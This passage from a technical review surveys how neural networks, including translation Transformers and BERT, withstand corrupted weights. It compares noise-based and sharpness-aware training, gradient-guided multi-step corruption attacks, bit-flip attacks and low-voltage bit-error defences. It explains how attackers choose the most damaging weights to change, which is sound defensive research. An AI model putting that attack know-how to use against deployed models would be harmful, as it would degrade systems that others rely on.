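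An upper limit can fall without the actual loss falling, so this argument only makes the result plausible. Stronger evidence comes from Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Jacobson and colleagues trained one group of networks with noise of 0.02 and another with 0.08, then tested both with noise of 0.02. The first group classified 99.9% of the training images correctly, and the second only 82.1%. On new images, the second group did slightly better, with 64.2% correct against 63.3%. When the test noise was raised to 0.05, the second group classified 54.3% of new images correctly and the first 43.7%.

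Training noise also lowers accuracy when the weights are noise-free. On CIFAR-100, training noise of 0.08 reduced this accuracy from 79.3% to 77.1%, which would make it a poor choice for hardware with very small errors. The best value against heavy noise may be higher than 0.08, since that was the largest constant noise tested.

### Why large SAM steps stall training

The best constant perturbation radius for SAM stayed at 0.2 or 0.3 at every noise level, so heavier test noise did not call for stronger perturbations in training. With a radius of 0.8, accuracy was 72.3% without noise and 19.0% at noise of 0.07, far below ordinary training.

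Jacobson and colleagues traced this to vanishing gradients. A long uphill step reaches very steep places, and the updates from there quickly drive the weights into a flat region, which may happen early, while the loss is still high. Gradients in that region are small, so later updates move the weights only slightly and training stalls before it reaches a low loss. The team measured much smaller gradients under SAM than under RWP, and SAM's weights travelled a much shorter total distance. SAM made the gradient larger in the two-weight valley, but that comparison was at a single point. Over a whole training run, SAM also changes which points the weights visit.

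RWP is less affected because random noise rarely points in a steep direction. Its perturbations were longer than SAM's but raised the loss much less during training.

The early part of training matters most because the learning rate is highest then. Jacobson and colleagues therefore started with no perturbation and increased it gradually. In the schedule that worked best overall, the standard deviation of RWP's noise grew steadily until a little after the halfway point of training and then stayed constant. SAM worked best when its radius reached its maximum after about a quarter of training.

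The gradual increase let both methods use stronger perturbations. SAM's best radius rose to 1.0, which had been ruinous when used from the start of training, and RWP's best noise rose to 0.1. Accuracy rose by 3.9 points for RWP and 6.6 for SAM at test noise of 0.07, but by less than one point at 0.02. The benefit also depended on the architecture. At noise of 0.07, RWP gained 4.5 points on a ResNet-50 but only one point on a wide ResNet, which Jacobson and colleagues attribute to the wide network's naturally smoother loss.

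### Simulated analogue hardware

Errors in real devices depend on the stored value in more complicated ways than the noise in these tests. Jacobson and colleagues therefore simulated two kinds of analogue memory, RRAM and SONOS, using error patterns that earlier researchers had measured. RRAM stores a weight in the resistance of a thin layer of material, while SONOS, a type of flash memory, stores it as trapped electric charge. RRAM disturbed the weights about ten times as much as SONOS.

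| Training method | RRAM (large errors) | SONOS (small errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.6% | 79.3% |
| SAM, best constant radius | 68.4% | 80.3% |
| SAM, increasing | 66.2% | 80.8% |
| RWP, best constant noise | 74.0% | 79.0% |
| RWP, increasing | 74.3% | 78.9% |

The main pattern held, with RWP ahead on RRAM and SAM ahead on SONOS. The paper reports that both methods improved on ordinary training on this hardware, but RWP was slightly worse than ordinary training on SONOS. The gradual increase did not always help. It lowered SAM's accuracy on RRAM by two points and made almost no difference to RWP.

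SONOS is also a weak test of tolerance, because the ordinary network reached 79.3% both on it and with perfect weights. There was no accuracy loss for training to prevent, and SAM's lead comes from its higher accuracy on undamaged weights. The RRAM result is more informative, because RWP gained almost nine points there and its networks varied less between noise draws.

### SAMSON and a different kind of noise

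Mordido, Henwood and colleagues (2022) had judged sharpness-aware training more favourably in *SAMSON*. Their method extends the scale-adjusted form of SAM by letting each weight move in proportion to its own magnitude, divided by a measure of the layer's range such as its largest weight. A weight half as large as the largest in its layer can therefore move the same distance in every layer. The method improved accuracy when no noise was added to the weights. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-34 reached 74.3% accuracy with ordinary training, 75.6% with SAM, 76.9% with the scale-adjusted version and 77.7% with SAMSON.

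The noise tests multiplied each weight by a random factor with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of up to 0.4. All three sharpness-aware methods beat ordinary training. SAMSON was generally the most robust, followed by the scale-adjusted version of SAM and then SAM itself. The gains were largest when the weights were also clipped, for example to between −0.2 and 0.2. Clipping forces a network to spread its computation across more weights, though it lowers accuracy when there is no noise.

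Mordido and colleagues also simulated phase-change memory, another analogue type, using error measurements from a million devices. They estimated how accurate ImageNet networks trained with clipped weights would be a year after being loaded onto the hardware, when the stored values would have drifted. The sharpness-aware networks again beat the ordinary one, and training with SAMSON preserved the most accuracy.

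*SAMSON* presents sharpness-aware training with clipping as an alternative to training with noise, which seems to conflict with the clear lead of random weight perturbation (RWP) under heavy noise at Sandia. The kind of noise may explain part of the difference. Multiplying a weight by a random factor barely changes it if it is near zero, whereas the Sandia noise disturbs small weights as much as large ones in the same filter. The comparison in *SAMSON* was also less favourable to noise training, because Mordido and colleagues set the training noise from device measurements, at about 3.8% of the layer's largest weight. Jacobson and colleagues tried many strengths and found that more than the expected amount of noise worked better. It is therefore unclear whether SAMSON would beat a well-tuned RWP.

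Networks with lower SAMSON sharpness lost less accuracy to noise, but the relationship was strong only among networks given the same kind of training, for example all with clipping or all with added noise. Sharpness is therefore a poor way to compare a clipped network with an unclipped one.

### Random noise and chosen flips

The errors in all of these damage tests were random and spread over all the weights, whereas an attacker who flips bits makes a few large changes and chooses where they go. Flipping the leading bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by about the magnitude of the layer's largest weight. With training noise of 0.08, a change that large is more than 12 standard deviations from the average, so RWP would practically never produce one during training.

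Random noise can still move the weights much further in total than a bit-flip attack. The 8-bit ResNet-18 that progressive bit search ruined with 13 flips has about 11.7 million weights. If the largest weight in each group counts as 1, noise of 0.07 on every weight has a total length of about 0.07 × √11,700,000, or 240. That is over 60 times the length of 13 leading-bit flips, which is about √13, or 3.6. Yet an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 still classifies 47% of images correctly after this noise, while the 13 flips reduced the ImageNet network almost to guessing. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

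Training against harmful directions does not necessarily make SAM better preparation for an attack than RWP. SAM spreads one short step over all the weights, while a bit flip makes a large change to a single weight. An attacker can also measure the loss after each flip and search again from the damaged network, which SAM's single uphill step does not imitate. RWP's better results under heavy noise don't show that it prepares a network better for attacks either, since a lower average curvature can leave a few very steep directions for an attacker to find.

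Neither the Sandia team nor Mordido and colleagues searched their trained networks for harmful bits. Pranto and colleagues have since tested SAM against actual bit flips. A useful experiment for RWP would be to run progressive bit search on 8-bit versions of the Sandia networks and count the flips needed to reduce each to the same accuracy.

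## Multi-step risk minimisation against parameter corruption

SAM trains against a single uphill step, but an attacker can take several, searching again after each one. Over two papers, a group at Peking University developed training against this kind of attacker. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) corrupted networks with a single step along the gradient and trained other networks to withstand it. In 2021, Zhang, Luo and colleagues introduced an attack and a defence that can both take several steps.

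### The corruptions an attacker may use

An allowed corruption changes at most n weights and has size at most e. The papers measure size either as the total length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) or as the largest change to any single weight. The same e allows much more corruption under the second measure. In a network of 20 million weights, for example, changing every weight by 0.001 has size 0.001 under the second measure but about 4.5 under the first.

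The worst corruption is the allowed change that raises the loss most. Finding it exactly is impractical, so Sun and colleagues use the gradient to make a linear approximation of the loss, which makes the answer easy to calculate. The attacker picks the n weights with the steepest gradients and moves each in the direction that raises the loss, either by e or, under the total-length rule, in proportion to its gradient.

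Suppose three weights have gradients of 3, −2 and 0.5, with n = 2 and e = 0.1. Under the per-weight rule, the first weight rises by 0.1, the second falls by 0.1 and the third does not change, so the estimated rise in loss is 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5. Under the total-length rule, the first two weights change by about 0.083 and −0.055, and the estimated rise is 0.36. Progressive bit search also uses the gradient to rank possible changes, but it can choose only from the few change sizes that a bit flip allows.

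### 10,000 random trials

Sun and colleagues calculated how little of the worst-case rise a random change captures. Let x be the slope term of a random change as a fraction of the worst case, ignoring its sign. With k weights, the probability density of x is proportional to

(1 − x²)^((k − 3)/2)

With a million weights, a random change has roughly a 1 in 10²³ chance of raising the loss by even 1% of the worst-case increase, so running more trials does not help.

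They checked this on a language model with 10,000 random changes of length 0.0005. In 99.5% of the trials, the loss moved by less than 0.00007. They estimated that a gradient-based change of the same length would move the loss by 0.044, over 600 times as much.

The difference is just as clear in accuracy. The table shows results for a ResNet-34 that starts at 72.5% accuracy on ImageNet, with the size limit applied to each weight. "Unchanged" means within 0.1 points.

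| Weights changed | Limit per weight | After random corruption | After gradient-based corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0001 | unchanged | 62.2% |
| All | 0.001 | unchanged | 22.2% |
| All | 0.01 | 30.3% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | unchanged | 67.5% |
| 100 | 1 | unchanged | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The rows with 100 weights are closest to a bit-flip attack, since flipping the leading bit of an 8-bit weight can change it by about 1. They show the same contrast as the bit-flip studies, in which 100 random flips had almost no effect but a dozen chosen ones ruined the network.

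But the one-step method is much less reliable at this size. In a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, changing 100 chosen weights by 1 had no effect, and changing them by 10 still left 44.8% accuracy. Progressive bit search needed only about 7 to 25 flips to ruin similar networks. Sun and colleagues proved that their method approaches the true worst case as e shrinks, if the loss curves smoothly upwards around the weights. The proof does not show that the method comes close to the worst case for a change as large as 1.

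### Which parts are most fragile

To find which parts of a network are most sensitive, Sun and colleagues attacked one type of component at a time, changing at most ten weights in each. The normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network, were the most fragile in both the ResNet-34 and a translation network, because a small error there shifts everything that follows. Convolutional layers were more fragile than fully connected ones, perhaps because the network applies the same filter at every position in an image. Embeddings (the tables that turn words into numbers) and attention layers were the least fragile.

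The finding about normalisation fits with the later attack by Abumandour and colleagues, whose targets included the normalisation weights of language models.

The damage also depended on which of the ResNet-34's four groups of layers was corrupted. A perturbation of length 5 to 100 weights in one group reduced ImageNet accuracy to between 1.4% and 2.5% for each of the first three groups, but only to 27.2% for the last. These results and the main text indicate that the early layers are less robust, although some captions in the paper's appendix describe them as more robust.

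In the translation network, a Transformer (the design behind today's language models), the last layers were the most vulnerable to corruption. BLEU scores a translation out of 100 by how closely it matches a human one. At a size limit of 1, corrupting the last decoder layer reduced the BLEU score from 35.3 to 21.9, while corrupting any other decoder layer left it above 34.

### Training against one step

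The first defence, adversarial corruption-resistant training (ACRT), minimises a mixture of two losses:

(1 − c)L(w) + cL(w + a)

Here w stands for the weights, a for the gradient-based corruption and c for the share given to the corrupted loss, which Sun and colleagues set to 0.5. Under the total-length rule, the tilted-plane approximation makes L(w + a) equal to L(w) + e|g|, where |g| is the length of the gradient. The mixture then becomes

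L(w) + ce|g|

so ACRT amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on steep slopes. On most tasks they minimised the first form directly because it gave better accuracy.

The table gives their results for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, under gradient-based corruption of all the weights.

| Total length of corruption | Ordinary training | ACRT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 96.1% |
| 0.1 | 89.8% | 94.6% |
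| 0.2 | 71.4% | 87.9% |
| 0.5 | 13.8% | 21.4% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.9% |

ACRT helped a lot against corruptions of length 0.2 but very little at 0.5, even though 0.5 was the length used in training. One likely reason is that each training corruption was chosen to harm a batch of 128 images, while the test used a gradient from the whole training set. A direction that harms one batch may not do much harm to the other images.

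ACRT made a language model far more resistant to corruption, as measured by perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text more accurately. At a corruption length of 18, perplexity rose from 70.1 to 452.0 with ordinary training, but only from 68.3 to 70.6 with ACRT. According to the appendix, ACRT had moved individual weights by up to 0.1 during training. In a model with millions of weights, this adds up to a length well over 100, so the test corruption was mild compared with the training corruption. Similarly, Jacobson and colleagues later found that training with more random noise than the test would contain gave the best results. On CIFAR-10, however, larger training corruptions raised the accuracy of the undamaged network only up to a point, then lowered it.

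Sun and colleagues note that an attacker would need access to the stored weights, which means the system has already been breached. Rowhammer weakens this argument because it can change the victim's memory without permission to write to it. But it can't make a tiny, precise change to every weight, and an attacker who could do that could replace the whole network instead. Gradient-based corruption of all the weights is therefore more useful as a measure of fragility than as a realistic attack.

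### Attacking in several steps

The gradient at the starting point may differ from the slope further away, so Zhang, Luo and colleagues recalculate it after each step. Their attack starts with no corruption and takes a short step in the direction that increases the loss. If the result breaks a limit, the attack replaces it with the nearest allowed corruption by keeping only the n largest changes and then shrinking their total length to e or, under the per-weight rule, cutting each change back to e. It then calculates the gradient at the corrupted weights and takes the next step. Each of the K steps has size 1.5e/K, so together they can reach the limit even if they don't all point the same way.

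The steep valley from the discussion of SAM shows the benefit. The loss is (100x² + y²)/2, the weights start at (0.01, 0.5), and the total length of the perturbation is at most 0.1. The gradient at the start is (1, 0.5), so a single step of length 0.1 moves x by 0.089 and y by 0.045, which raises the loss by 0.51.

With K = 2, the first step has length 0.075 and leads to about (0.077, 0.534). The gradient there is (7.7, 0.53), almost entirely along x. After the second step, the corruption is (0.142, 0.039), with length 0.147. Shrinking it to length 0.1 gives (0.096, 0.026). This raises the loss by 0.58, compared with a true maximum of 0.60, so recomputing the gradient recovered most of the increase that the single step had missed.

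The difference was much larger in a real network. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues corrupted the parameters of a 101-layer ResNet that started at 94.5% accuracy. A single step of length 0.1 reduced accuracy to 82.8%, and the multi-step attack with the same limit reduced it to 55.1%.

### Averaging the loss along the way

The defence runs this attack inside the training loop. For each batch of training examples, it works as follows:

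1. Set the corruption to zero and calculate the loss at the current weights.
2. Take one step of the attack and calculate the loss on the same batch at the corrupted weights. Continue until there have been K steps.
3. Average the K + 1 losses, and update the original weights to lower that average.

If a₁ to a_K are the successive corruptions, the quantity to minimise is

[L(w) + L(w + a₁) + … + L(w + a_K)] / (K + 1)

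Zhang and colleagues call this multi-step risk minimisation. It exposes the network to corruptions of several sizes, while ACRT uses only one size. They found that the defence can disrupt early learning, so they began with K = 0, which is ordinary training. They switched the defence on after about 10 of 200 passes through the data on CIFAR-10, and after about 30 of 70 on a German-to-English translation task. Each defended step takes about K + 1 times as long as an ordinary one. Memory use less than doubles because the method keeps only a running sum of the gradients.

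The earlier methods are closely related to this one. With K = 1, the average weights the clean loss and one corrupted loss equally, which is ACRT with c = 0.5. Setting c to 1 in ACRT removes the clean loss and gives SAM. Adversarial weight perturbation also trains on a single corrupted loss, but it alters the training images as well.

Zhang and colleagues support the method with a limit on the error rate on new data. If the loss curves upwards around the weights, then with high probability

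error on new data ≤ error on training data + average rise under corruption + R

A second version uses the worst-case rise. Both versions suggest that a flatter basin should help a network on new data, but the remainder R, roughly √(C/2m), is very large. Here m is the number of training examples and C is at least (k/2) log(1 + |w|²/e²). The CIFAR-10 network has about 42 million weights and 50,000 training images. Even if the length of its weight vector, |w|, were only 0.1, the same as e, R would be about 12. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the limit guarantees nothing for this network. The limit also applies to undamaged weights, so it isn't evidence that the network will tolerate damage.

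### Results on images and translation

The table gives a selection of results for the ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10.

| Change to the weights | Size | Ordinary training | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.5% | 96.3% |
| Gradient-based, total length | 0.1 | 82.8% | 94.5% |
| | 0.2 | 49.7% | 88.2% |
| | 0.5 | 19.7% | 41.7% |
| Multi-step, total length | 0.05 | 89.8% | 95.1% |
| | 0.10 | 55.1% | 55.3% |
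| Multi-step, 100 weights, limit per weight | 0.0005 | 12.8% | 21.7% |
| | 0.001 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Normal noise, standard deviation | 0.01 | 21.3% | 29.1% |
| Uniform noise, range either way | 0.01 | 17.1% | 93.0% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | – | 84.0% | 92.2% |

The appendix gives K = 1 for the CIFAR-10 defence, so the defended column shows results for ACRT with a training length of 0.1. These results are not evidence that taking several steps in training helps.

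At length 0.1, the defence undid nearly all the damage from the one-step attack used in its training, but almost none from the multi-step attack. Defences against bit flips showed the same weakness when researchers attacked them with new search methods.

The largest improvement in the table, from 17.1% to 93.0% under uniform noise, is the least convincing. Uniform noise between −0.01 and 0.01 has a standard deviation of about 0.006, and over millions of weights the shape of the noise distribution should matter little. Yet this noise hurt the ordinary network more than normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 did, and normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 left the same network at 92.5%. An unlucky draw or an error in the table could explain the 17.1%.

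The results for 100 weights are hard to reconcile with the others. Changing 100 weights by at most 0.0005 each gives a total length of at most 0.005. That corruption is well within the total-length attack's limit of 0.02, but at that limit the attack reduced accuracy only to 94.0%. The same mismatch appears in the other three tasks. Either the total-length attack failed to find far worse corruptions within its limit, or the experiments applied the two limits on different scales. If the attack failed to find them, its results greatly overstate how robust both networks are.

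The German-to-English task did use K = 2, and there the defence did better. The table gives BLEU scores.

| Change to the weights | Size | Ordinary training | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.3 | 35.9 |
| Multi-step, total length | 0.30 | 19.1 | 33.7 |
| | 0.35 | 15.1 | 22.9 |
| Multi-step, 100 weights, limit per weight | 0.005 | 18.3 | 35.7 |
| | 0.01 | 1.6 | 28.1 |
| Normal noise, standard deviation | 0.03 | 30.3 | 33.4 |
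| Rounding to 6 bits | – | 34.1 | 35.1 |

Here the defended network resisted the multi-step attack itself, including the version that changes only 100 weights. But the protection weakened quickly as the corruption grew, and the network lost nearly 11 points when the corruption's total length rose from 0.30 to 0.35.

### Are the extra steps worth it?

Zhang and colleagues also compared their defence with SAM and adversarial weight perturbation. The multi-step attacks in this table limit how much each weight can change. The first three rows give accuracy or, for VOC (finding objects in photographs), average precision. The last three rows give BLEU scores.

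| Task and damage | Ordinary | SAM | Adversarial weight perturbation | Averaged defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4-bit rounding | 84.0 | 89.5 | 88.1 | 92.5 |
| VOC, attack at 0.0001 | 43.6 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 64.8 |
| VOC, 5-bit rounding | 55.5 | 54.5 | 58.8 | 65.8 |
| English–Vietnamese, attack at 0.0005 | 6.7 | 27.9 | 28.7 | 28.6 |
| German–English, attack at 0.0005 | 24.9 | 30.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |
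| German–English, 6-bit rounding | 34.1 | 35.1 | 34.9 | 35.1 |

Against deliberate corruption, the older methods perform nearly as well as the averaged defence, and sometimes better. The averaged defence has a clearer lead when the image networks' parameters are rounded. On CIFAR-10, that lead must come from keeping the clean loss in the mixture, because the defence used only one step there.

On the German–English task, the undamaged model scored highest with two steps (K = 2), reaching a BLEU score of 35.88, compared with 35.81 for K = 3. For K = 1, the paper gives both 35.69 and 35.83 under what appear to be the same settings. If the second figure is correct, the second step adds only 0.05 points, about the same as the variation between training runs. Each defended training step takes three times as long as an ordinary one with K = 2, compared with twice as long with K = 1.

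A test on BERT, an older pretrained language model, has similar problems. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT further to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. SAM and adversarial weight perturbation failed to converge at any setting they tried, while their own defence raised accuracy from 92.0% to 92.8%. That is about seven more correct answers on 873 sentences, which they used both to develop and to test the model. They attribute their method's success to averaging several risks, but the appendix again gives K = 1, so the clean loss probably kept the training stable. They also reported only ordinary accuracy, not accuracy after BERT's weights are changed.

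### A defended network with an undefended layer

The average over a whole network can hide a weak layer. Zhang and colleagues attacked the last decoder layer of their translation networks by changing 100 of its weights, then trained new networks with the defence applied to that layer alone.

| Task and training | No damage | Attack on the whole network | Attack on the last decoder layer |
|---|---|---|---|
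| English–Vietnamese, ordinary | 30.6 | 16.5 | 1.0 |
| English–Vietnamese, all layers defended | 31.1 | 30.7 | 17.4 |
| English–Vietnamese, last layer defended | 31.2 | 12.3 | 30.0 |
| German–English, ordinary | 35.3 | 18.3 | 0.0 |
| German–English, all layers defended | 35.9 | 35.7 | 0.8 |
| German–English, last layer defended | 35.4 | 18.1 | 22.5 |

The German–English network with every layer defended seems almost immune to the attack on the whole network, but the attack on its last layer destroys its performance. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the attacks on the last layer allowed changes four or five times as large. Even so, an adaptive attacker would look for this kind of weak spot. Defending only the last layer protects that layer well but leaves the rest of the network about as fragile as before, or slightly more so.

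### What later work found about extra steps

No independent group seems to have repeated these damage tests, but several have studied SAM with more than one uphill step. Most were interested in accuracy on new data. Foret and colleagues tried extra steps in their original paper. Near the end of training on CIFAR-10, five steps reached a loss only about 3% higher than one step did. Test accuracy hardly changed, though on CIFAR-100 several steps gave a statistically significant improvement. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found no improvement in accuracy from extra steps.

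*1st-Order Magic* (2024) reports that a wide ResNet trained with two, three or five uphill steps reached a sharper solution than one trained with a single step. But the paper measured sharpness with a single uphill step, which favours the network trained that way.

These versions of SAM use only the gradient from the last point they reach, whereas the multi-step defence averages the gradients from all the points because it minimises their average loss. In *Lookbehind-SAM*, Mordido, Malviya and colleagues (2023) tested a similar average as a baseline and credited it to a 2023 paper by Kim and others, although Zhang and colleagues had published the idea two years earlier. This baseline did not beat SAM on ImageNet.

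The method of Mordido and colleagues keeps a second copy of the weights and updates it after every uphill step, using the gradient found there. It then moves the real weights part of the way towards the copy. Mordido and colleagues never pull the corruption back inside the original limit, and they found that going further out worked better than staying within it. Most of the benefit came early in training, when Zhang and colleagues had to leave their defence off.

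On the same German–English data, but with a different training set-up, ordinary training scored 34.9, SAM scored 34.8, and the new method with two steps reached as much as 35.2. This supports the modest accuracy gain that Zhang and colleagues reported for undamaged networks. The new method also kept the most accuracy when Mordido and colleagues multiplied the weights by random factors. They updated the networks' batch normalisation statistics after applying this noise, which may have repaired some of the damage, but the owner of a network under attack wouldn't know to do this.

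*Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) provides similar evidence from CIFAR-100, where methods that combined the gradients from every step generally beat SAM. According to the paper, the last gradient drifts away from the original uphill direction as the number of steps grows. Combining the gradients therefore seems to matter more than finding a worse corruption. But the comparison measured the accuracy of undamaged networks, so it doesn't show which method produces networks that best tolerate corruption.

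### How far this is from a bit flip

Zhang and colleagues mention bit flips as a motivation but do not test them. Their experiments use the two gradient attacks, random noise, and rounding. Rounding is the closest of these to what happens to stored weights in practice, but it changes them much less than a bit flip can. In their 4-bit scheme, stored values are spaced a seventh of the group's largest weight apart, so rounding moves a weight by at most a fourteenth of that largest weight. Flipping the leading bit of an 8-bit weight moves it about 14 times as far.

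The corruptions used in training were smaller still, moving no weight by more than 0.0006 on the German–English task. The bit flip in the earlier example, which turned 0.05 into −1.23, was a change about 2,000 times as large. The tests that change 100 weights resemble a bit-flip attack in that they concentrate the damage, and the defence helped there. But the translation tests changed each of those weights by at most 0.02, and on CIFAR-10 the benefit had already disappeared at 0.001.

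Duan, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks*, distinguish attacks that change a few weights, such as bit flips, from those that make small changes to many weights and those that make coordinated changes to whole filters or layers. They argue that a defence built for one kind may fail against another, and that retraining is often impractical for networks already in use.

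Duan and colleagues' alternative, PARDEF, protects the weights without changing the training. It shuffles and rescales the network's channels with a secret key, which preserves the outputs but makes it harder for an attacker to find the sensitive weights. It then stores the weights in an error-correcting code. They report lower attack success rates for all three kinds of change. However, PARDEF protects the stored file before the computer loads it, and they exclude tampering with weights already in memory, where Rowhammer flips bits.

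## Sharpness-aware training and random-error training for low-precision networks

When weights are stored in 8 bits or fewer, flipping one bit changes a weight by at most about the size of the largest weight in its layer, so a flat loss basin is more likely to help than it is with 32-bit weights. Researchers have trained such networks either with a version of SAM, which flattens the basin, or with random bit flips during training.

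### Sparse networks and sharper basins

For any given input, many units in a network output zero, and some chips save time by skipping multiplications by zero. Penalizing large outputs during training makes more of them zero, so the network runs faster on these chips. In *FlatENN*, Malhotra and Gupta (2023) asked whether the resulting sparse networks tolerate memory faults as well as ordinary networks do.

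They trained a 4-bit LeNet-5, a small early convolutional network, on pictures of clothing, and a 4-bit ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The penalty raised the share of zeros from 43% to 84% in LeNet-5 and from 53% to 75% in ResNet-18, and changed accuracy by no more than half a point. They then damaged randomly chosen memory cells by flipping the stored bit, fixing it at 0 or fixing it at 1. They tested fault rates up to 5% for LeNet-5 and up to 3% for ResNet-18, which became unusable at higher rates. If the rate counts bits, 3% for a 4-bit ResNet-18 means over a million faulty bits.

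Under bit flips, the sparse networks were up to 11.1 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary LeNet-5 and up to 8.0 points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-18. Stuck cells did less harm, because a cell stuck at 0 changes nothing if the stored bit was already 0.

Malhotra and Gupta plotted the loss of both LeNet-5 networks along two random directions and found that the sparse one lay in a sharper basin. They conclude that sharpness explains its lower tolerance to faults, but the plot shows only that the two occur together. Fewer units contribute to each output in a sparse network, and this loss of redundancy could cause both the sharper basin and the greater harm from faults.

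### Sharpness-aware quantisation

They then retrained the networks with sharpness-aware quantisation, a 2021 adaptation of SAM. Low-precision training keeps a precise copy of each weight and rounds it before calculating the loss. Plain SAM doesn't account for the rounding, which can cancel a short uphill step. Sharpness-aware quantisation calculates the uphill step at the rounded weights and adds it to them, so it flattens the loss around the values that the memory will hold. Each update needs two gradients, so they trained these networks for half as many passes through the data as the others.

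The table gives the largest gain in accuracy over ordinary training, in percentage points.

| Network | Fault | Ordinary network | Sparse network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, up to 5% faults | Bit flips | 15.8 | 19.5 |
| | Stuck at 0 | 5.2 | 7.9 |
| | Stuck at 1 | 4.7 | 7.6 |
| ResNet-18, up to 3% faults | Bit flips | 12.5 | 14.0 |
| | Stuck at 0 | 14.9 | 12.6 |
| | Stuck at 1 | 14.9 | 12.6 |

The paper writes these gains as percentages, but they add up only if they are percentage points. At a 5% bit-flip rate, the sparse LeNet-5 was 11.13 points behind the ordinary one, gained 19.50 points from the new training and finished 8.37 points ahead.

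Without faults, the method raised accuracy by at most 0.35 points, so nearly all of the gain comes from better fault tolerance. Malhotra and Gupta chose the size of the uphill step for the best accuracy without faults, so a larger step might have given more protection. Flattening did not fully make up for sparsity, as the sparse LeNet-5 still scored 7.5 points lower than an ordinary LeNet-5 trained the same way.

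*Memory Faults in Activation-sparse Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Malhotra and Gupta, 2024) reports the same main accuracy figures as the earlier paper, so it is not independent confirmation. It adds that the sparse ResNet-18 also lay in a sharper basin. On a chip design that skips zeros, the extra zeros from sparsity reduced running time by 33% for ResNet-18 and 53% for LeNet-5.

These experiments support flat-basin training more directly than the tests with small noise, because they used real bit flips. But the flips were random, and neither paper searched for the most harmful ones.

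### Choosing a number encoding

Lowering a chip's voltage saves energy but causes more memory errors. In *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020) sought networks that tolerate these errors. A voltage low enough to flip 1% of bits cuts the memory's energy use by about 30%. Ordinary error-correcting codes help little at that rate, because they can repair only one flip per word and 13.5% of 64-bit words contain two or more.

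The main network was an 8-bit image classifier with 5.5 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. Each result is an average over 50 random sets of bit flips. Unlike many deployed networks, it stored everything in 8 bits, including the biases and normalisation weights.

The method of encoding weights as integers had a surprisingly large effect on robustness to bit flips. Without flips, five encodings gave accuracies between 95.4% and 95.7%. Flipping 0.05% of the bits reduced accuracy to 14.0% with one scale for the whole network, but only to 94.5% with a separate scale for each layer. A single scale has to fit the largest weight in the network, so a flip can change a weight in a layer of small weights by many times its normal size.

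With 0.5% of bits flipped, accuracy fell to 75.2% for the version with a separate scale for each layer. The best encoding kept 88.7%. It fits the range to the lowest and highest weight in each layer, stores the result as an unsigned integer, and rounds to the nearest value instead of cutting off the fraction as common software does. Fitting the range alone lowered accuracy to 59.2%. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the sign bit, which no longer matches the weight's sign when the range is not centered on zero. This explanation seems incomplete, because a given flip changes the weight by almost the same amount in signed and unsigned storage.

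Rounding mattered most at low precision. In a 4-bit network with a bit-flip rate of 0.5%, it raised accuracy from 9.6% to 92.3%. Without flips, the difference was only half a percentage point.

### Why weight clipping helps

Clipping weights to between −c and c during training, as in the SAMSON tests, shrinks the range the integers must cover, which limits how far a bit flip can move a weight. But this smaller movement doesn't help by itself, because a layer's output shrinks along with its weights.

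For example, a unit might multiply ten inputs, each equal to 1, by ten weights and add the products. The largest weight sets the quantization scale, and the leading bit of one weight flips.

| Weights | Output | Error from the flip | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1.0, nine of 0 | 1.0 | about 1.0 | 100% |
| One of 0.1, nine of 0 | 0.1 | about 0.1 | 100% |
| Ten of 0.1 | 1.0 | about 0.1 | 10% |

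Spreading the same output over ten small weights reduces the relative error tenfold, while shrinking the weights alone does not reduce it. Clipping pushes a network towards the last row. The usual loss for classifiers keeps falling as the network becomes more confident, and high confidence requires large differences between the class scores. When no single weight can be large, the network has to use many weights to produce those differences.

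Stutz and colleagues tested this explanation by lowering the training target for the right class from 100% to 90%, which reduces the need for large scores. With weights clipped at 0.15 and 1% of bits flipped, this change lowered accuracy from 86.9% to 70.6%, about the same as for an unclipped network. Clipping too tightly, at 0.025, prevented the network from reaching high confidence and reduced its accuracy without flips to 92.9%.

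The sparse networks may have lacked this redundancy, since the penalty on outputs leaves fewer units active, whereas clipping puts more weights to use.

### Flipping random bits during training

Random bit error training makes a new set of random flips at each step, flipping each stored bit with a small probability p. It calculates the gradient with the damaged weights, adds it to the gradient for the intact weights, and applies the sum to the precise copy of the weights. Training can fail if the flips start too early, so they begin only once the loss has fallen below a threshold.

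The method resembles RWP, but random flips leave most weights alone and move some by as much as a real fault would.

*Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) extended the earlier work by giving each layer its own clipping limit, since some layers naturally have much larger weights than others. The table gives accuracy for the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network, with the best encoding throughout. Training with flips used p = 1%.

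| Training | No flips | 0.5% of bits | 1% | 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best encoding only | 95.7% | 88.7% | 68.0% | 31.4% |
| One clipping limit | 95.2% | 93.1% | 91.1% | 87.8% |
| One limit and random flips | 95.1% | 93.6% | 92.6% | 91.4% |
| Limit per layer | 95.0% | 93.8% | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| Limit per layer and random flips | 95.4% | 94.4% | 93.6% | 93.0% |

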